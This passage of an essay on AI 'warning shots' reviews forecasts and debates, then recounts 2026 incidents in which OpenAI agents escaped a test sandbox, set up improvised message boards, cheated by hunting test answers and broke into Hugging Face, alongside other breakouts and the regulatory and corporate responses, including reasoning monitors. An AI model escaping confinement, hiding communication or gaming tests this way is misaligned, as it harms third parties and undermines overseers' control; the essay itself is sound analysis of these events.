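|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, ten minutes | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| Concerned, one hour | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| Sceptics, ten minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Sceptics, one hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The concerned group's answer changed direction between versions, so it is weak evidence either way. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that most participants seem to have considered everything the event would reveal about the world, and AI that had killed many people would be more dangerous than most of them expected. A rise in risk therefore does not mean that forecasters expected the warning itself to do harm. The fall to 17% is more interesting because it suggests that some concerned experts, given an hour, expected the reaction to outweigh the bad news. Attention without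 a disaster also mattered to some of them, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the project credited the greater interest from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), asked about an "administrative disempowerment" warning by 2030. AI systems might, for example, keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze a significant share of its assets for over a year. Five experts gave this a 37% chance on average and thought it would make extinction 1.9 times as likely. Eight superforecasters gave it 16%. Their average estimate of extinction risk was thirteen times as high if the warning occurred, but only because one of them went from 0.1% to 10%.

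Another question in the study, close to Soares's prediction, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and a panel of experts would then find that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Seven superforecasters gave this a 6% chance on average. That figure is the chance of both the disaster and the poor response, so it does not show how likely they thought a poor response would be after a disaster.

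These opinions date from 2023, before today's AI agents, and come from tiny samples. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters still expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before AI could kill 10% of humanity. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time for this to happen.

### How a response can backfire

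Bensinger thought that a response to a warning shot could easily make things worse. The warning might convince everyone that AI is powerful and important, which would attract more investment. Strict rules would probably come first in the countries with the most safety-conscious developers, and would slow those developers more than their reckless rivals. A public backlash could turn machine learning researchers against AI safety. Or a government might ban private development and build the technology itself, which Bensinger expected to go worse.

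Soares argued that a good outcome requires people to get many things right at once, while a shock changes only how afraid they are. He considered a hypothetical warning in 2023, with advanced AI arriving in 2050, and gave an 85% chance that it would have no major effect, 12% that it would make the situation a lot worse and 3% that it would make it a lot better. Bensinger called these numbers very unreliable. The argument also assumes that a random change would probably make the situation worse. If the present course is nearly hopeless, as Soares believed, there is less to lose, and he acknowledged that some gambles might then be necessary.

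In a comment on Soares's post, Jacob Cannell compared AI to the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a novel, and the physicist Leo Szilard later realised that they were feasible. Once Szilard had recruited Einstein, governments listened and built the bomb as fast as they could. Cannell concluded that it might be just as well that AI researchers had not yet convinced the most prestigious experts, because governments would predictably accelerate AI development.

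The example is good because the governments understood the physics correctly and still raced. But a government can control its atomic bombs. One that understood misalignment would know that winning an AI race might not give it control of anything, so the comparison is closest when officials understand the power of AI but not the problem of controlling it. The commenter quanticle feared this, and thought US officials mostly meant things like biased data when they spoke of AI safety.

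A warning can also divide the public. A comment under the essay *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that after COVID-19 about half of the United States no longer wanted vaccines. That is an exaggeration, but the pandemic did turn some people against vaccines, which are one of the best defences against the next pandemic.

### Preparing to use a shock

The If Anyone Builds It page cites the US response to the September 11 attacks as a precedent for turning a minor AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence. The terrorists were based mainly in Afghanistan, but the United States went on to topple the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

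The precedent shows that a shock can quickly produce drastic action. It also shows that the action may not fit the threat, and that the best-prepared group wins whether or not it is right. Advocates of a ban would be competing with companies that want to build defensive AI and with officials who want to beat China, and both already have plans and money.

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues for preparing the public in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*. Elmore objects to allies who hope a disaster will rescue them, and describes how one might unfold. In Elmore's scenario, an AI that runs intensive care equipment decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and relatives of a prominent victim suspect murder. By the time investigators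 find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest.

Elmore thinks that an event works as a warning when people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was such an event for Elmore, who had studied whether machines could master language and left another career within months to campaign. By contrast, Elmore says, AI safety researchers had agreed that deceptive behaviour in a model would be a reason to shut everything down, but argued about what it meant when an Anthropic experiment found it. Elmore therefore wants to teach people a general view of AI risk instead of particular scenarios. Elmore's organisation does this work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the hospital story is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that people will understand a disaster without preparation.

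The 2026 LessWrong post that argues for MIRI's position gives a longer list of conditions. A warning should be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People should attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development, and a workable policy should be ready. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure meets some of these conditions. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to stop pumping fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the shortages made a deep impression even though the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. But people already expect cyberattacks, and the most likely reaction to one that used AI is more spending on AI for defence. The post concludes that there may well be no warning that produces an adequate response.

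That conclusion depends partly on MIRI's goal of a worldwide halt, which requires public hostility to AI development. Hubinger and Shah's hope requires only that a few companies take a failure seriously, which could happen after an incident the public never notices.

The EA Forum post that predicts clumsy early failures argues that preparation is valuable because the response could go either way. It suggests that people decide in advance how they would react, before panic and self-interest affect their judgement. Others have proposed asking politicians or military leaders to agree beforehand that a particular demonstration would require action. Such commitments are the most direct answer to Gwern, since people who have written down what would count as a warning cannot so easily call it a minor bug afterwards. They would also make some existing promises more useful by requiring people to specify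 what evidence would lead them to act. Before the incidents of 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

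## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The first serious test of such promises came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack when they had fewer safeguards than its public products. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to the agents cheating by looking for answers to their test. Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI* that METR, a research nonprofit, counted more than 700 agents in the attack.

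The known harm was small. The agents obtained some private data and login credentials and took control of a group of research computers at OpenAI itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with public models or datasets. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. It said the incident had not affected its customers' data.

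Anthropic then searched its own records and found three similar cases, and Meta disclosed one on 6 August. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data and that the companies were slow to disclose them. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Google told the public after nearly two months, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

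OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. An outside investigator agreed, and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

### Why this incident drew attention

In Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an AI policy analyst asked in August why this incident had alarmed officials when earlier ones had not. Two earlier cases had not led to much. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could break out of its test environment and had posted on public web pages without instruction. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims.

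The analyst answers that the July incident made a good story and that the companies themselves told people it mattered. By contrast, Anthropic had put the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page technical document, and lesser-known security firms had published the details of the Mexican attack. The analyst concludes that people have to create warning shots by how they present events.

The Mexican case did far more damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, which is good evidence that the amount of harm does not determine the amount of alarm. But a human attacker directed the Mexican attack, so officials could see it as ordinary crime with better tools. The Mythos escape is a closer comparison, and the difference in presentation is a plausible explanation for the different reactions. The analyst also mentions another explanation, that OpenAI's agents had found and used previously unknown security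 flaws, which made their attack more serious than Anthropic's cases.

OpenAI had overlooked warnings of its own. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. They closed one route, wiped the message board without realising its importance, and let the tests resume. Three days later the agents had built a new board. The episode fits Gwern's worry that people will mistake a warning for an easily patched bug, even though the people involved were specialists at the company that had built the agents.

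Attention to the July incident was uneven. In the first days, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Interest returned in late August, when researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation. Platformer later pointed out that no US rule had required OpenAI to reveal so much. The public understood the warning partly because OpenAI, which was responsible for it, chose to let outside researchers investigate.

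### What governments did

The official response began within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. By October, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, there were so many investigations, bills, pledges and task forces that they were hard to track. Dempsey warns that "a lot of this may be churn". The main steps differed greatly in legal force.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
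|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee call OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a briefing | A request |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI to keep its records | A letter suggesting that OpenAI may have broken the law |
| 20 August | Alabama demands documents from OpenAI | Subpoena |
| September | California opens an investigation, then demands information on 30 September | Subpoena |
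| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary |
| By mid-October | The EU's AI Office opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Rests on a binding law that may not cover the incident |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | Voluntary |
| 23 November | The UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework | An appeal |

The subpoenas require OpenAI to hand over information but do not limit what it may build. The attorneys general cited consumer protection and data privacy laws. Fischer and Presta explain that US law against computer crime is hard to apply because prosecutors must prove that someone intended the unauthorised access.

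At the end of November, no US federal law clearly required a company to report that its agents had broken out. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the start of 2027 set a normal limit of 72 hours but use essentially the same narrow definition. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

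The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, and the AI Office found the report insufficient and began to investigate. But the attack arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious damage to property. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding.

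Some of the government response began before July. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed their laws in 2025. In June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to its most capable models, as the newsletter X-Risk Daily reported, and bills on AI exports were gaining support from both parties. The incidents gave officials a reason to use existing laws but had not led to a comparable new one by early December.

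The most prominent new measure was the White House accord, a single page in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord's vague reference to future laws leaves room for something stricter.

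At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also ordered government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

International steps were no stronger. Countries including France and Canada, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres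 asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

China paid attention too. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes the investor Kevin Xu, who saw "more similarities than differences" between Chinese and American safety concerns. This slightly supports Mau's guess that an accident would give the two countries a shared interest. But a government that sees AI as a matter of national security may also want the strongest models for itself.

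### What companies did

OpenAI changed more than any government required. It locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models intended for release. On 18 August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its systems, and it delayed a release, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). When it published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company said the cost and delay to its research were significant.

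OpenAI also now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If the system raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI found that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had already been using such monitors elsewhere, but not on the tests in question.

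OpenAI kept its commercial direction despite the slowdown. On 29 September it presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu writes that during Altman's speech, the *New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks. Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

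On 28 July, over a thousand employees across the AI industry published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains the fear that AI systems could then improve too fast for people to oversee. The letter called on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow this automation.

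In November, Amodei proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A company that can afford the compliance costs may well gain from the restrictions, but that would not make them useless.

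On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate, but within days he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game perplexity and that it misses much of what makes models capable.

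These proposals, which had not been adopted as of early December, would restrict the building of more powerful systems, so they address the danger Soares worries about much more directly than the subpoenas do.

### Whether people overread the incident

Some critics thought OpenAI had turned a security failure into an advertisement. In *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the company's first statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Higgins (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that observers had uncritically accepted the industry's claims about how powerful the agents were. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, similarly said that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and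 kept it running despite warning signs.

OpenAI's own tests support part of this. When a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, its tendency to attack computer systems in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold. The agents in the incident had weak safeguards, so their behavior is a poor guide to how often a public product would attack systems. It is still a warning about control, because OpenAI had meant to confine the agents and they got out.

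A separate dispute concerned a viral essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which described the agents as three successive "civilizations". Wright (2026), in *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, reports that critics accused Patel of fanciful speculation. The researcher Anil Seth, whom Marcus (2026) quotes in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to the language but agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies needed much better testing and containment. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander described the incident more plainly as an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators had not intended. Readers can accept that description without deciding whether the agents resembled a society or were conscious.

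### What else changed people's minds

The incident was one of several shocks. In early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could "kill us all" before the decade ends. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) attributes the public attention to both the resignation and the hack. California had opened its investigation before the resignation, but the White House accord came after both.

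AI capabilities had also been rising quickly. Anthropic's Mythos had shown hacking ability comparable to a state's by March, and in April the company began a project to prepare for the resulting security problems. The employees' letter appeared only a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, but it was mainly about the automation of research, and its organisers probably began earlier, since collecting a thousand signatures takes time. Protesters against the AI race had marched in San Francisco on 11 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its agents.

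In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow development. The Straits Times also mentions local anger about data centres, with congressional elections due on 3 November. Politicians therefore had reasons to act beyond one break-in, though a single poll cannot separate these causes or show how much opinion had changed.

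### How the predictions fared

Soares's prediction that governments would not respond adequately had held up by early December. No government had adopted a binding limit on building more powerful AI because of the incidents, and a US company could still decide for itself whether to continue a dangerous training run. But this is a weak test of his prediction, because the incident had killed nobody and fewer than five months had passed, whereas the US ban on funding gain-of-function research took about six years. Both optimists and pessimists would have expected new legislation to take longer than five months, so its absence should not change either side's view much.

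The speed of the response fits the pessimistic view less well. Two months after a break-in that did little lasting harm, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a safety document at the White House. Anyone who expected governments to ignore everything short of mass deaths was wrong. But Soares had predicted inadequate action, and a voluntary one-page document that leaves the companies to police themselves fits that prediction.

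Hubinger and Shah expected companies to act, and their predictions held up better. OpenAI paused training before any government told it to, and its new monitoring is the kind of specific technique Shah had in mind. Their hope that a warning would change several companies is harder to judge. A prediction market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, would resolve yes only if at least two organisations changed focus after a single event, and traders gave this an 18% chance in December 2025. OpenAI probably counts as one. Anthropic usefully searched its records and published a report on its own cases, but this was hardly a change of direction.

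The fear of misdirected action was partly justified. Attorneys general looked for violations of privacy and consumer law, and the signatories of the accord promised to stop their tools from hacking. Better security helps people keep control of AI agents, but it does little about a future system that is much better at getting around it. There is less evidence that the response made things worse, although Trump's promise to expand data centres shows that alarm about AI can coincide with efforts to speed up its development.

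Soares and Yudkowsky's "Lemoine effect", in which people become less alarmed as incidents repeat, had not appeared by the autumn. The Mexican hack and the Mythos escape drew little reaction, but the July incident drew a strong one, and each later discovery added to the pressure. Dempsey cites one count of tens of thousands of incidents across the industry. If such events become routine, the effect could still appear.

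Another prediction market, from 2022, gave a 7% chance that some event would change mainstream researchers' minds by 2028. Its deadline has not passed, but in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) already thinks a weaker version of his view has "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. That version holds that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction. Soares is not a neutral judge of this, and his evidence included September's wave of resignations and public warnings as well as the hack.

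Soares wrote a *New York Times* editorial about the incident's importance, according to the newsletter Against Moloch. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he said in an October podcast interview that the incident gave him hope, because it had shown parts of his argument in public without any known lasting harm. But he and his MIRI colleagues complained that OpenAI had come only "kinda-sorta clean" in July and that the truth had turned out to be much worse, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book appeared.

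Soares had also misjudged what would help. When Coxon contacted him shortly before resigning, he suggested organising colleagues instead of resigning. He later said in an interview that he was "super glad" Coxon had ignored the advice. But in the same interview, he still put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%.
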